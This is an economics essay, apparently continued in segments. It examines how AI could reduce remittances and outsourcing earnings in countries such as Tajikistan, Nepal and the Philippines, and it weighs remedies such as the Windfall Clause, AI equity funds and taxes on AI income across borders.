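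Once the payments stop, the family loses all the money instead of 3 or 6 per cent of it. The Fijian households' income would drop from 633 Fijian dollars a fortnight to 67, below the 444 they had been spending.

For the home country, it therefore matters a great deal whether AI lowers many migrants' pay a little or puts a few of them out of work. Tajikistan shows how much. Remittances were equal to 47.9 per cent of its GDP in 2024, and the World Bank's matrix for 2021 attributes 79 per cent of them to Russia, so money from Russia was worth about 38 per cent of GDP. If a tenth of the senders in Russia lose their jobs and stop sending, the loss is

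0.479 × 0.79 × 0.10 ≈ 3.8 per cent of GDP

If they all keep their jobs but earn a tenth less, and the elasticity is 0.3, the loss is

0.479 × 0.79 × 0.10 × 0.3 ≈ 1.1 per cent of GDP

Migrants' total earnings fall by a tenth in both cases, but the lost jobs cost Tajikistan more than three times as much.

Both inputs need updating. Tajikistan's remittances reached 57.7 per cent of GDP in 2025. GlobalSource Partners' *Remittance riches shore up Tajikistan's external accounts*, an analyst's note, puts Russia's share of remittances at 90 per cent. The note does not explain how the share was derived, but a rise since 2021 is plausible because the war in Ukraine has increased Russia's demand for male workers.

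| Loss to Tajikistan, % of GDP | Older inputs (47.9% and 79%) | Newer inputs (57.7% and 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of senders in Russia stop sending | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| All earn a tenth less, elasticity 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| All earn a tenth less, elasticity 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The Fijian elasticity may be too low for Tajikistan, because remittances include the pay that seasonal workers bring home. A seasonal worker who earns 10% less has roughly 10% less to bring back.

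### How the loss spreads

Tajikistan's GDP was about $14 billion in 2024, so a loss of 3.8 per cent would be about $540 million a year. If families cut their spending by 65 cents for each dollar of lost income, as the Fijian households did, shops and other sellers would lose about $350 million in sales. The families would cover the rest by saving less.

The effect on local producers depends on how much of that spending went on imports. Imported food alone makes up more than half of what Tajik households buy, according to the IMF's *Republic of Tajikistan Third Review Under the Policy Coordination Instrument* (2026). If half of the lost sales are imports, local farmers, barbers and builders lose the other $175 million. They then spend less too, and so do the people they buy from. If everyone cuts back in the same proportions, the total fall in local output comes to

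$175 million / (1 − 0.65 × 0.5) ≈ $260 million

This is about 1.8 per cent of GDP. Output falls by less than families' income because foreign producers bear part of the loss.

Imports fall by less than the inflow of foreign currency, at least at first, so the Tajik somoni tends to weaken. In 2025, by contrast, strong remittances helped push the somoni up by 18 per cent against the dollar between January and October and kept the price of imported goods stable. If a weaker somoni raised the price of imported food by 10 per cent, the average household's cost of living would rise by at least 5 per cent, and families with nobody abroad would also pay more. Families whose relatives still had jobs in Russia would lose less, because they would get more somoni for their roubles.

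The central bank can slow the currency's fall by selling reserves. Tajikistan held $5.5 billion in September 2025, enough to pay for about eight months of imports, though 27 per cent of it was gold. GlobalSource Partners also reports a current account surplus of 18.2 per cent of GDP for the year to March 2026. Even if families kept buying as many imports as before, remittances would have to fall by almost a third to use up that surplus. If a tenth of migrants lost their jobs, it would be a disaster for their relatives, but the country could still pay for its imports.

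A shock as large as the last Russian one would be far harder to absorb. Remittances to Tajikistan fell by 57 per cent after the rouble collapsed, apparently between 2014 and 2016, according to Asia-Plus' *World Bank* (2025). The same fall today would turn the surplus into a deficit of about 15 per cent of GDP before families cut their imports. They would have to cut them deeply because the country earns little from exporting goods. Asia-Plus' *The lifeline of a nation* (2025) reports that it exported goods worth $1.95 billion in 2024 and imported $7.9 billion.

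The government loses revenue soon after the shops do. Tajikistan charges 14 per cent value-added tax, so a $350 million fall in spending could cost it up to $43 million a year, plus some import duty. Higher family spending helped raise tax revenue by 28 per cent in the first half of 2025, and The Times of Central Asia's *Tajikistan's Budget Revenues Reach 95.7% of Annual Target in Ten Months* (2026) links strong revenue in 2026 to rising imports and remittances as well as tax reform. The IMF warns that a fall in remittances would also raise government spending, because affected households and returning migrants would need support.

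If revenue falls short, Tajikistan's government plans to postpone construction projects. This would protect the budget but cut building jobs just as builders came home from Russia looking for them. About 60 per cent of the country's temporary migrants had no job before they left, so many would return to the lack of work that made them leave.

Bank loans are a newer risk. Lending to Tajik households has grown by more than a third a year for three years, and its share of all bank loans rose from 55 per cent at the end of 2022 to 70 per cent in September 2025. Many of the borrowers are new to banks. Some presumably repay with money from Russia, and if that money falls, banks that expect missed payments may stop lending even to shopkeepers with no relatives abroad. The damage should be limited because bank lending totals only about 15 per cent of Tajikistan's GDP, but it could be greater in countries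 where households owe much more.

Remittances also pay for houses. When the money stops, families leave houses half-built and some put land up for sale, which lowers the value of property that other people have pledged as collateral for loans. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in Tajikistan.

Poorer families probably suffer most. About 36 per cent of the poorest Tajik households receive remittances every month, compared with 27 per cent of the richest. When remittances fell in 2008–09, some children dropped out of school and families relied more on unsafe medical treatment. A national loss of 1 or 2 per cent of GDP can include a great deal of such hardship.

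### When a call centre closes instead

A loss of service exports lowers GDP directly, because the work takes place inside the country. In the earlier example, a call-centre firm earned $100 million in foreign revenue and spent $15 million of it on imported software and equipment, so closing the firm would reduce GDP by $85 million even before anyone cut their spending. Losing $100 million of remittances lowers GDP only when families start to spend less.

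Lost remittances and lost outsourcing wages also affect different people. Remittances reach villages and small towns as well as cities, while outsourcing firms concentrate their payrolls in places like Manila, Cebu and Bengaluru. When an outsourcing firm closes, the state loses income tax and social contributions from the next payroll onward. The café downstairs and the drivers who work the night shift lose customers within days. The landlord may be protected until the lease ends, but then have no other tenant who needs six floors with backup generators. If the landlord borrowed to build the tower, the bank's loan is also at risk.

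Banks often find it easier to lend to call-centre workers than to migrants' families, because the workers have payslips from a company in the same city. Layoffs therefore directly put mortgages and car loans at risk. But former call-centre workers have more options than a builder who comes home to a Tajik village, because they live where new employers might open, speak good English and can start the next week.

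A Filipino nurse in London can send more money to a sister who loses her call-centre job in Manila, but no relative abroad makes up the landlord's losses or the lost payroll taxes.

### The Iran war as a test

The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel started bombing Iran, is an example of a sudden fall in demand for migrants in several host countries. *Gulf Recession Forecast Puts Pakistan's Remittance Lifeline at Risk* (Hayat and Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the IMF expects the Gulf states' combined economy to shrink by 4.8 per cent in 2026, and those of Kuwait and Qatar by more than 15 per cent.

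In Nepal, remittances rose even as hiring for work abroad fell sharply. About 1.9 million Nepalis, nearly 60 per cent of those who work abroad, are in the Gulf. By late September new labour approvals had fallen by 52 per cent since the war began, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Gulf job opportunities are narrowing for Nepalis* (2026). Migrants sent home a record 2.363 trillion rupees in the financial year that ended in mid-July, 37.1 per cent more than the year before, The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal's remittance boom is hiding a hiring bust* (2026) reports. Part of the increase comes from the exchange rate, since Nepal ties its currency to India's, which has weakened against the dollar. Two thirds of that financial year had also passed before the war began.

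The main explanation is that remittances depend on how many migrants are abroad, whereas approvals count only new ones. Suppose 400,000 Nepalis normally leave for the Gulf each year and 400,000 come back. If departures halve and returns stay the same, the number in the Gulf drops by 200,000 in a year, or about 10 per cent. Remittances would fall by about as much, and a few good months beforehand could easily hide the drop. Migrants who fear losing their jobs may also send their savings home early. *Filipino migrant workers and the Iran war's impact* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that Jeremaiah Opiniano, who runs a migration institute in Manila, suspects Filipinos in the Gulf did this.

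In *External Demand, Domestic Monetary Conditions, and Remittance Dynamics in Nepal*, Malla (2026) also found a slow response. In annual data from 1993 to 2024, remittances rose with economic output in the countries where Nepalis work. When remittances departed from their long-run level, about a quarter of the gap closed each year. This is weak evidence on its own, because both series grew for most of three decades and the data cover only 32 years. Malla's central forecast for 2030 also puts remittances at 28.3 per cent of GDP, below the 32.3 per cent they had already reached in 2025.

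If AI reduces the hiring of migrants, departures will probably again fall first, and remittances a year or more later. Finance ministries that watch only the remittance total would notice the decline late. Employment figures can also be misleading. An Abu Dhabi hotel sent a Nepali chef home on unpaid leave in March and promised to call him back in three or four months, but he was still waiting nearly seven months later. He was still formally employed, much like Philippine call-centre workers on floating status, but he was losing 7,000 dirhams (about $1,900) a month.

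Remittances to the Philippines were 2 per cent higher in April than a year earlier, the weakest growth in nearly four years. According to *OFW remittances face a slowdown as global uncertainties grow* (Guay, 2026), the central bank expects growth of 3 per cent for 2026 and the bank Maybank expects 2.8 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent in 2025. By mid-June, only 10,446 of the more than two million Filipinos who work abroad had come home on government flights. One reason to stay abroad is that the government gives returning workers at most 20,000 pesos to start a business. A property salesman in the Emirates told Cepeda that he sends home 35 per cent of his monthly salary of 50,000 pesos, so the full grant would replace his remittances for about five weeks.

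Many migrants' families in the Philippines have little money to fall back on if they lose income from abroad. In a Boston Consulting Group survey, 64 per cent of them could not pay a hospital bill of 10,000 pesos (about $165) without borrowing or using health insurance.

Pakistan's remittances, nearly half of which come from the Gulf, have also been at record levels. But its current account has worsened because it imports most of its energy and oil costs almost $96 a barrel. The IMF forecasts a deficit of $4.4 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, for the year to June 2027, after a small surplus. Remittances from the Gulf are worth nearly 5 per cent of Pakistan's GDP, so losing a tenth of them would increase that deficit by about half. A technology that cut demand for migrant workers would not usually raise fuel prices as well.

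The war's effects differ from AI's in other ways. The IMF expects the Gulf economies to grow by about 9 per cent in 2027 if the fighting ends early in the year, and many employers will then want their workers back, which they won't if they have bought machines to replace them. Migrants can also go elsewhere to escape a regional war, which is harder with a new technology. The Kathmandu Post's *Europe emerges as major destination for Nepali workers as Gulf uncertainties grow* (2026) reports that more than 53,000 Nepalis received approvals for 24 European countries in the first 11 months of the last financial year. But AI should spread more slowly than a war, which would give families more time to adjust.

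### Deportations, taxes and blocked transfers

Governments can reduce remittances without any change in the demand for labour, and several are doing so. The US tax on remittances has a small effect compared with job losses. If it cuts flows by 1.6 per cent, as the preliminary estimate that Huang cites suggests, Honduras would lose about 0.5 per cent of GDP. Honduras would lose 3 per cent if a tenth of the Hondurans who send money home lost their jobs and stopped sending it. Many senders can also avoid the tax by using a bank account or a debit card, because it applies mainly to transfers paid for in cash.

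Deportation has the same effect on a family as a lost job, since the payments stop and the worker comes home unemployed. But an American employer whose roofer is deported still needs a roofer, so other migrants may get more work or better pay and send more home. When a machine takes over the job, other migrants' families get no such benefit. Fear of deportation can also raise remittances for a time, as it did with those sent to Guatemala and Honduras in 2025.

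Bland's *Putin Visits Tajikistan as Pressure Mounts on Migrants in Russia* (2026) reports that the World Bank expects Russia's tighter migration rules and weaker economy to reduce what Tajiks send home. GlobalSource Partners' analyst expects the money to keep coming even after the war in Ukraine, because Russia is short of young workers. So far there is little sign of a fall. Radio Azattyk's *В Таджикистане заявили о сокращении трудовой миграции за рубеж* reports that more than 702,000 people left Tajikistan to work abroad in 2025, and that the head of the country's statistics agency said the number was 1.7 per cent lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier but would not give the total.

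Sanctions can block remittances even when migrants have work. On 16 November 2026 the European Union sanctioned Unistream, a Russian bank that many Tajiks use to send money home. The bank expects little disruption because it settles transfers in roubles and other regional currencies. After US sanctions in 2023, it stopped sending dollars and euros to Tajikistan but continued to send roubles.

To estimate how much of a fall in remittances is due to AI, researchers would need to compare occupations across host countries. A war in the Gulf hurts Nepali cooks and drivers there but not those in Malaysia, and a US tax on remittances affects clerks and roofers alike. If AI were the cause, remittances from clerks and programmers should fall in several host countries at once, while those from roofers should hold steady. Official remittance figures generally don't include the sender's occupation, so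 researchers would need to survey migrants or use records from transfer companies.

### Does AI close the route to growth through cheap labour?

South Korea, Taiwan and later China grew much richer, largely by exporting goods made with cheap labour. Export earnings paid for machinery and schools, workers became more productive, wages rose, and the simplest factories moved to poorer countries. India and the Philippines took a similar route by exporting services from call centres and software firms.

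Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), argue that AI could erode poor countries' main advantage, plentiful labour. If machines do the same work for less, the price of what a country sells falls relative to what it buys, which economists call a worsening of its terms of trade. Suppose a country sells office work at $10 an hour and needs 100 hours to pay for a machine. If AI pushes the price down to $5, the country needs 200 hours. The profits from AI go mainly to a few companies in a few countries, and the governments of poorer countries cannot tax them. Some poor countries could become poorer in absolute terms even as the world became richer.

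An IMF working paper, *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), models this with one rich region and one poor one. "Robots" stand for any technology that can replace workers. Wages are higher in the rich region, so its firms already use more robots and gain more when robots improve. Robots then become a better investment there, so savings flow from the poor region to the rich one, and output in the poor region falls for a time. If robots replace unskilled workers and complement skilled ones, the poor region's terms of trade also worsen permanently, because it mostly sells unskilled work.

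The last step applies only partly to the AI of 2026. Today's AI agents compete most directly with programmers, clerks and support staff, who make up a larger share of workers in rich countries than in poor ones. If office work becomes cheap while building and care work stay scarce, the pay of builders and nurses working abroad could buy more than before, which would benefit the countries that send them. India and the Philippines would have reason to worry about their outsourcing exports, which set them apart from other poor countries. The original version of the argument would apply much more widely if cheap mobile robots arrived.

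The argument about savings and profits holds whichever workers AI replaces, as long as the best investments and the companies that earn the profits are in rich countries. Apart from China, this is largely true of the AI industry.

### Gains from cheap AI and a weaker currency

Poorer countries can also buy AI, and it may help them most where skilled people are scarce. An accountant in Tegucigalpa who uses AI to serve three times as many small firms may bring bookkeeping to businesses that never had any. Those businesses could then get loans and hire.

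The effect of cheaper AI on jobs depends on whether it replaces workers or makes them more useful. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models an economy like those of Latin America, where about half of workers are informal, meaning they have no labour protection and mostly pay no income tax. Formal firms in the model import AI. They expand and hire when cheaper AI makes workers more useful, but when it replaces workers, demand for formal workers weakens and more people fall back on informal work such as street trading.

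The model's result depends on how easily the economists assume AI can replace a worker, so it does not establish which of these outcomes will happen. It also leaves out a fall in remittances, which would make the bad case worse. Displaced clerks can live from selling food on the street only if their neighbours have money, and in Honduras, where more than two thirds of workers are informal, much of that money comes from relatives in the United States. A fall in remittances would also leave less foreign currency to pay for AI subscriptions.

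A weaker currency is a second way for the economy to adjust. Large remittances make a country's other exports expensive, so losing them should make those exports cheaper. If the somoni fell by 15 per cent and Tajik wages stayed the same, a textile factory's wage bill would be 15 per cent lower in dollars. But Tajikistan would have to raise its goods exports about 28 per cent above their 2024 level to replace $540 million of lost remittances. That would probably take years, because factories need power, roads and buyers as well as low wages. Workers would also ask for higher pay as imported food became more expensive.

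Some countries cannot easily adjust this way. El Salvador uses the US dollar, so its exports become cheaper only if wages and prices fall, which usually takes a long period of high unemployment. Nepal could change its currency's peg to the Indian rupee, but the government would be reluctant because most of the country's trade is with India.

A weaker currency also does little to protect work that AI can already do. If the peso fell by 10 per cent, an offshore contact that costs a client $3 would cost about $2.70. A contact that AI resolves costs $1.39 at Fin's price, including the earlier allowance for wrong answers. The peso would have to lose more than half its value for the offshore contact to match that, and imported fuel would then cost Filipinos more than twice as much.

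## Profit-sharing promises and ownership stakes in AI companies

A weaker currency and cheaper AI would make up for only part of what a country like the Philippines could lose. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to move money from those who profit from AI to those who don't. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls such deliberate efforts benefit sharing. It says companies and governments could share the resources for building AI (such as chips, data and skilled people), access to finished AI systems, or money from AI profits and taxes.

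Money is the closest substitute for lost wages. A family in Honduras that loses $300 a month from Texas can't buy food with computing time. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may prove redundant if markets spread AI cheaply without it. This is a fair concern about sharing access to AI, but a poor argument against sharing money, because cheap AI is what threatens the jobs of clerks in Manila.

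Some supporters of benefit-sharing want faster growth in poor countries, and others want those countries to control their own technology. Governments of leading AI states may also have strategic reasons to share. They could offer benefits to countries that adopt their safety rules or exclude a rival's suppliers, and rivals who expect a share even if they lose the race to advanced AI have less reason to cut corners on safety. But a government that shares benefits to win allies can threaten to withdraw them. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect competition between the United States and China to shape who gets what. They also point to medical research, where poorer countries supply genetic samples but usually don't get the resulting products.

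### How the Windfall Clause works

In the best-known plan for sharing AI profits, companies would promise a share before they had much to give away. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a company sign a contract with a distributor, an organisation that would receive and spend part of any extremely large profits. Signing is voluntary, but the contract then binds the parent company and its subsidiaries.

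Each year the company adds up the whole group's profits before income tax and divides them by world output, as estimated by a body such as the World Bank. Using world output as the yardstick means that ordinary economic growth doesn't turn a normal profit into a windfall. The rates work like income tax bands, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. O'Keefe and colleagues offer this schedule as an illustration:

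| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this band | The band if world output is $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | up to $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | above $12 trillion |

A company with $300 billion in profit owes nothing on the first $120 billion and 1 per cent of the other $180 billion, or $1.8 billion. A company with $2.4 trillion owes 1 per cent of the $1.08 trillion in the second band ($10.8 billion) and 20 per cent of the $1.2 trillion above it ($240 billion), or $250.8 billion in all.

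| Annual profit | Share of world output | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 0.25% | $1.8 billion | 0.6% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $250.8 billion | 10.5% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.17 trillion | 18.1% |

The amount owed never jumps, so a company always keeps more by earning more. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company that earned enough to owe anything. A few of the largest technology companies have probably passed the first threshold since then, but a company with $160 billion in profit would owe only $400 million.

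### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues describe three bodies that could distribute the money. One is a fund run by experts from several countries, who would give grants to the projects that improve welfare most per dollar. Another is a trust that would treat everyone alive as an equal beneficiary. If it paid out the whole $250.8 billion in cash, each person would get about $30 a year, compared with the $660 that a migrant's relative receives on average. The third is a fund that would pay teams to use AI for the UN's development goals.

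None of these distributors would target countries that lose remittances or export contracts. The trust would pay a banker in Luxembourg as much as a builder's family in Tajikistan. The expert fund would probably favour the poorest countries over the Philippines, though the poorest countries sell hardly any office work abroad. But O'Keefe and colleagues list reducing AI's harms, such as unemployment, as one possible use of the money, so a signatory and its distributor could agree in their contract to cover lost foreign earnings.

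### Enforcing the promise

If the company doesn't pay, the distributor can sue. American courts often enforce promises to charities, particularly when a charity has acted on them. The 1 per cent band also strengthens the distributor's case, because a company that has made small payments for years can't easily argue that it never meant to be bound.

By the time the large payments fall due, though, the company would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend the distributor in court, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues concede this and suggest choosing countries with reliable courts, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor any AI that would help the company win the case.

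A company could also try to keep its profits out of the calculation. It might book them in a sister company, pay them out as dividends before the bill arrives, or sell its AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the contract can cover the whole group's profits wherever it earns them, that the law limits dividends to what is left after a company's debts, and that the sale price counts as profit.

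Heavy spending is harder to address because a company that puts all its revenue into developing the next model reports no profit. The contract could base payments on the company's stock market value instead, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

### Losses without a windfall

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, objects that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. CIP's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues that a company with more than 1 per cent of world output could overturn or ignore its promise, and that governments would probably break it up or nationalise it before then. The United States broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue peaked at about 0.4 per cent of world output. CIP prefers earlier measures, such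 as spreading ownership of AI companies, sharing computing power and developing tools that make workers more useful.

(CIP also makes the clause look stingier than it is. It puts the payment from a company that earns 10 per cent of world output at about 1.81 per cent of profits. The payment is 1.81 per cent of world output, which is 18 per cent of the company's profits.)

The late start matters even more to countries that sell labour, because they can lose their income without any company making a windfall. The clerk in Manila might lose her job whether one AI company earned $2.4 trillion or twenty earned $120 billion each, but the single company would owe $250.8 billion and the twenty would owe nothing.

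Much of the gain from replacing an offshore support worker never becomes an AI company's profit. In the earlier example using Fin's price and resolution rate, the client's spending on offshore staff fell from $3 to $0.72 per contact, a loss of $2.28 for Manila. Fin's owner received about $0.75 of that as revenue, and the client kept most of the rest. Even if Fin's owner gave all of that revenue to Manila, it would cover only about a third of the loss.

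O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause for an unlikely future in which one or a few companies become enormously profitable, and they want other policies to handle everything else.

### Why companies might sign

A company that signs a profit-sharing promise gets credit for its generosity at once and pays later, if ever. O'Keefe and colleagues think such a company could recruit idealistic researchers more cheaply and face less pressure for special taxes or nationalisation. Similar political worries have prompted a company to offer money before. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium when the United States was building the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size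 of the profits.

Signing the clause could still put a company at a disadvantage if investors prefer rivals that haven't signed. To counter this, the company could pay the distributor in shares and give new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough, and that the clause may not be worth pursuing if investors would still have an incentive to prefer rivals.

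In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use a mathematical model to work out when a company benefits from joining such a clause. Companies race to build AI that transforms the economy, and each decides how much care to take, knowing that care slows it down. The fastest company wins the prize, and the more care it took, the more likely the world is to avoid a disaster that leaves every company with nothing. Fear of losing makes companies careless, but if the winner has to give its prize away, they lose less by falling behind and can take more care.

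In their main example there are two companies. Each values winning at 1, a rival's win at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. Without a clause, the chance of avoiding disaster averages 0.77, and each company has an even chance of winning, so the value it can expect is

0.77 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58

If both companies pledge the entire prize, neither has a reason to be careless, and disaster doesn't happen. Each then gets the value it places on the prize going to good causes. A company therefore does better by joining if it values a dollar given away at 58 cents or more. With five companies the race is more dangerous, and the same formulas give a lower threshold of about 33 cents.

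Bova and colleagues conclude that companies gain from joining the clause under a wide range of conditions, and gain more as the race becomes more dangerous. They also find that companies rarely want to scrap the clause once they learn who is ahead, although the leader would prefer a weaker one.

This seems to me too strong a reading of the numbers for ordinary companies, whose shareholders mostly want the dollar themselves.

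It is a lot to expect a pension fund to value a donated dollar at 58 cents. The clause in the model also takes effect only if every competitor signs, which today would include the Chinese developers, and the best results require companies to pledge the whole prize. Under the illustrative schedule, even a company that earned 10 per cent of world output would give away only 18 per cent of its profit. If companies valued a donated dollar at 60 cents, a pledge of that size would cut the chance of disaster in the two-company example only from 23 to 20 per cent.

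### Whether shareholders could stop the payments

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may donate company money if they reasonably believe the gift serves the company. Courts there rarely second-guess them. But judges have used the tax rules as a guide to what is reasonable, and those rules let a company deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of its taxable income. The larger payments under the clause would exceed that limit.

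O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They imagine a company that in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the promise had an expected cost of about $650 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Shareholders would also have only about three years after the signing to sue.

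The example is now out of date. If a company has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the same profit in ten years, the expected cost by the same method is about $170 billion, and directors would struggle to justify spending that much on goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive, since a company becomes less likely to sign as its prospects improve. Dennis and colleagues are more doubtful about the law in general, and think the obligations could outweigh any benefit to a company's reputation. A tax would avoid the problem, because it binds companies whether or not their shareholders agree.

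### Funds that own AI shares

Poorer countries could also share in AI profits as part-owners, without waiting for a windfall. Dennis and colleagues describe an international version of the "AI Growth Bond", which Casey, Roy and Rockall proposed for Britain in 2024. A public body or a group of governments would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain, from chipmakers to developers, and pay out the dividends internationally.

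The shares are attractive because they work as insurance. Suppose a fund holds $100 billion in shares. If AI replaces much office work and the shares triple, the fund gains $200 billion just when its members need it. If AI disappoints and the shares halve, the fund loses $50 billion, but most office workers still have their jobs.

Shares in AI companies are imperfect insurance against lost wages because their value depends on profits. If competition makes AI very cheap, Manila could lose its outsourcing contracts while AI companies' shares fall. Dividends may also be small. At 1 per cent a year, $100 billion of shares pays $1 billion, so a fund would have to sell shares to cover a large loss. The fund would also need $100 billion to buy the shares in the first place. Their market price already reflects the profits that investors expect, so a fund that borrows to buy them gains only if they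 earn more than the loan costs. Honduras can hardly take that risk with the reserves it needs for fuel and medicine.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version, a "Sovereign Automation Fund" that would give people, possibly everyone in the world, votes as well as dividends. Companies would get used to sharing profits from the start, and the public would have some say over AI. But directors often have defences against anyone who tries to buy more than 10 or 15 per cent of a company, and large stakes in several competitors could break antitrust law. Alphabet's share structure would rule out a meaningful stake. A fund with small, non-voting stakes would avoid most of these problems, but it would give the public no say over AI.

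Companies could solve the problem of the purchase price by donating the shares. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a version of the clause in which a company issues shares to a non-profit once the company's profits or market value pass a threshold.

### What OpenAI and other companies have committed

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, once had a rule that resembled the Windfall Clause. Its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI restructured in autumn 2025, and its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a stake in the company instead. The stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes the foundation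 the largest charity in the United States, as Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) notes.

The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that nearly all of this went to 208 community organisations in the United States, for purposes such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports a second round of $9.5 million and a commitment of another $50 million for 2026.

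Much larger sums should follow. In March 2026, the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, part of which counts towards an earlier $25 billion commitment (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The money is for medical research, jobs and the economy, protection against AI's risks, and community programmes. The plans include no cash payments to households and no fixed share for any country.

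Some of this could still reach people abroad. The foundation plans to pay for open medical data that researchers anywhere can use, and for work on deadly diseases that attract too little funding. A new treatment might be worth more to a Kenyan family than a small cash payment, but it would not replace a labeller's wages. The jobs programme could in principle support displaced workers in Manila as well as in Ohio, though Taylor does not name any countries.

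In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues reviewed companies in the AI supply chain and found no company other than OpenAI whose structure required it to distribute profits above a set level. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public good against shareholders' returns, but this status doesn't require it to give profits away.

OpenAI has also discussed giving away shares directly. УНН's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story, reported in July that the company had offered 5 per cent of its shares to the US government. The shares would go into an American sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, according to *OpenAI Offers US Government a 5% Equity Stake* (Torres, 2026). American taxpayers would therefore receive the gains on these shares, including any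 from selling software that replaces workers in Manila or Bengaluru.

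## Taxing AI income across borders

A government can tax an AI company's profit only where international rules give it the right to do so. Under those rules, the Philippines has a strong claim to tax the income of a contact centre in Manila, but almost no claim to tax the income of the AI company that replaces it.

### What happens to a $10 million contract

Suppose an American retailer pays a Manila firm $10 million a year to answer about 3.3 million customer queries at $3 each. If the Manila firm's costs are in the same proportions as those in the earlier call-centre example, it pays $5 million in wages and makes $1.5 million in profit. Suppose also that the Philippine government collects a fifth of the wages in income tax and social contributions ($1 million), a fifth of the profit ($300,000), and another $300,000 in sales tax when the staff spend their pay. Many outsourcing firms have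 tax breaks that would lower the total.

The retailer then switches to an American AI service. For simplicity, the AI resolves every query at Fin's published price of $0.99, and the AI company keeps 30 per cent of its revenue as profit.

| Each year | Manila firm | AI subscription |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer pays | $10 million | $3.3 million |
| Wages in the Philippines, before tax | $5 million | none |
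| Philippine tax revenue | $1.6 million | none |
| The retailer's extra profit | none | $6.7 million |
| The AI company's profit | none | $1 million |
| US federal tax on both profits, at 21% | none | $1.6 million |

The tax revenue moves from Manila to Washington. (The two amounts match only because of the numbers chosen.) The United States would collect less if the retailer passed its savings on to shoppers, or if the AI company spent its profit on developing the next model.

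Most of the gain goes to the retailer. Even if the Philippines could tax the AI company's whole profit at 25 per cent, it would collect $250,000, less than a sixth of the revenue it lost.

### Why remote sellers escape tax

A country can normally tax the profits of companies based there, but it can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or factory. Human Rights Watch traces this rule to the 1920s and notes that thousands of treaties between pairs of countries now contain it. An outsourcing firm with offices and staff in Manila pays tax in the Philippines even if its owners are American, but the Philippines normally can't tax the profits of a foreign AI company that has no offices or staff there.

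The rule made sense when a company needed people in a country to do much business there. Facebook has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there. According to an analysis cited by Human Rights Watch, six large American technology companies earned nearly half of their revenue abroad between 2015 and 2024, but booked only 30 per cent of their estimated taxes to foreign governments.

### Digital services taxes and withholding taxes

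Some countries get around the rule by taxing sales instead of profits. A digital services tax takes a small percentage of what a foreign company earns from local users, whether or not it has an office there. Kenya introduced one in 2021 at 1.5 per cent, and it raised $5 million in 2024. Kenya then replaced it with a levy equal to 3 per cent of revenue. Together, the two taxes raised $12 million in the latest financial year for which Human Rights Watch has figures, about 0.2 per cent of what Kenyan migrants send home.

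A withholding tax makes the local customer collect the tax. If a Philippine bank owes an American AI company $1 million and the rate is 5 per cent, the bank pays $950,000 to the company and $50,000 to the government. The tax office only has to deal with the bank, which it can locate and penalise.

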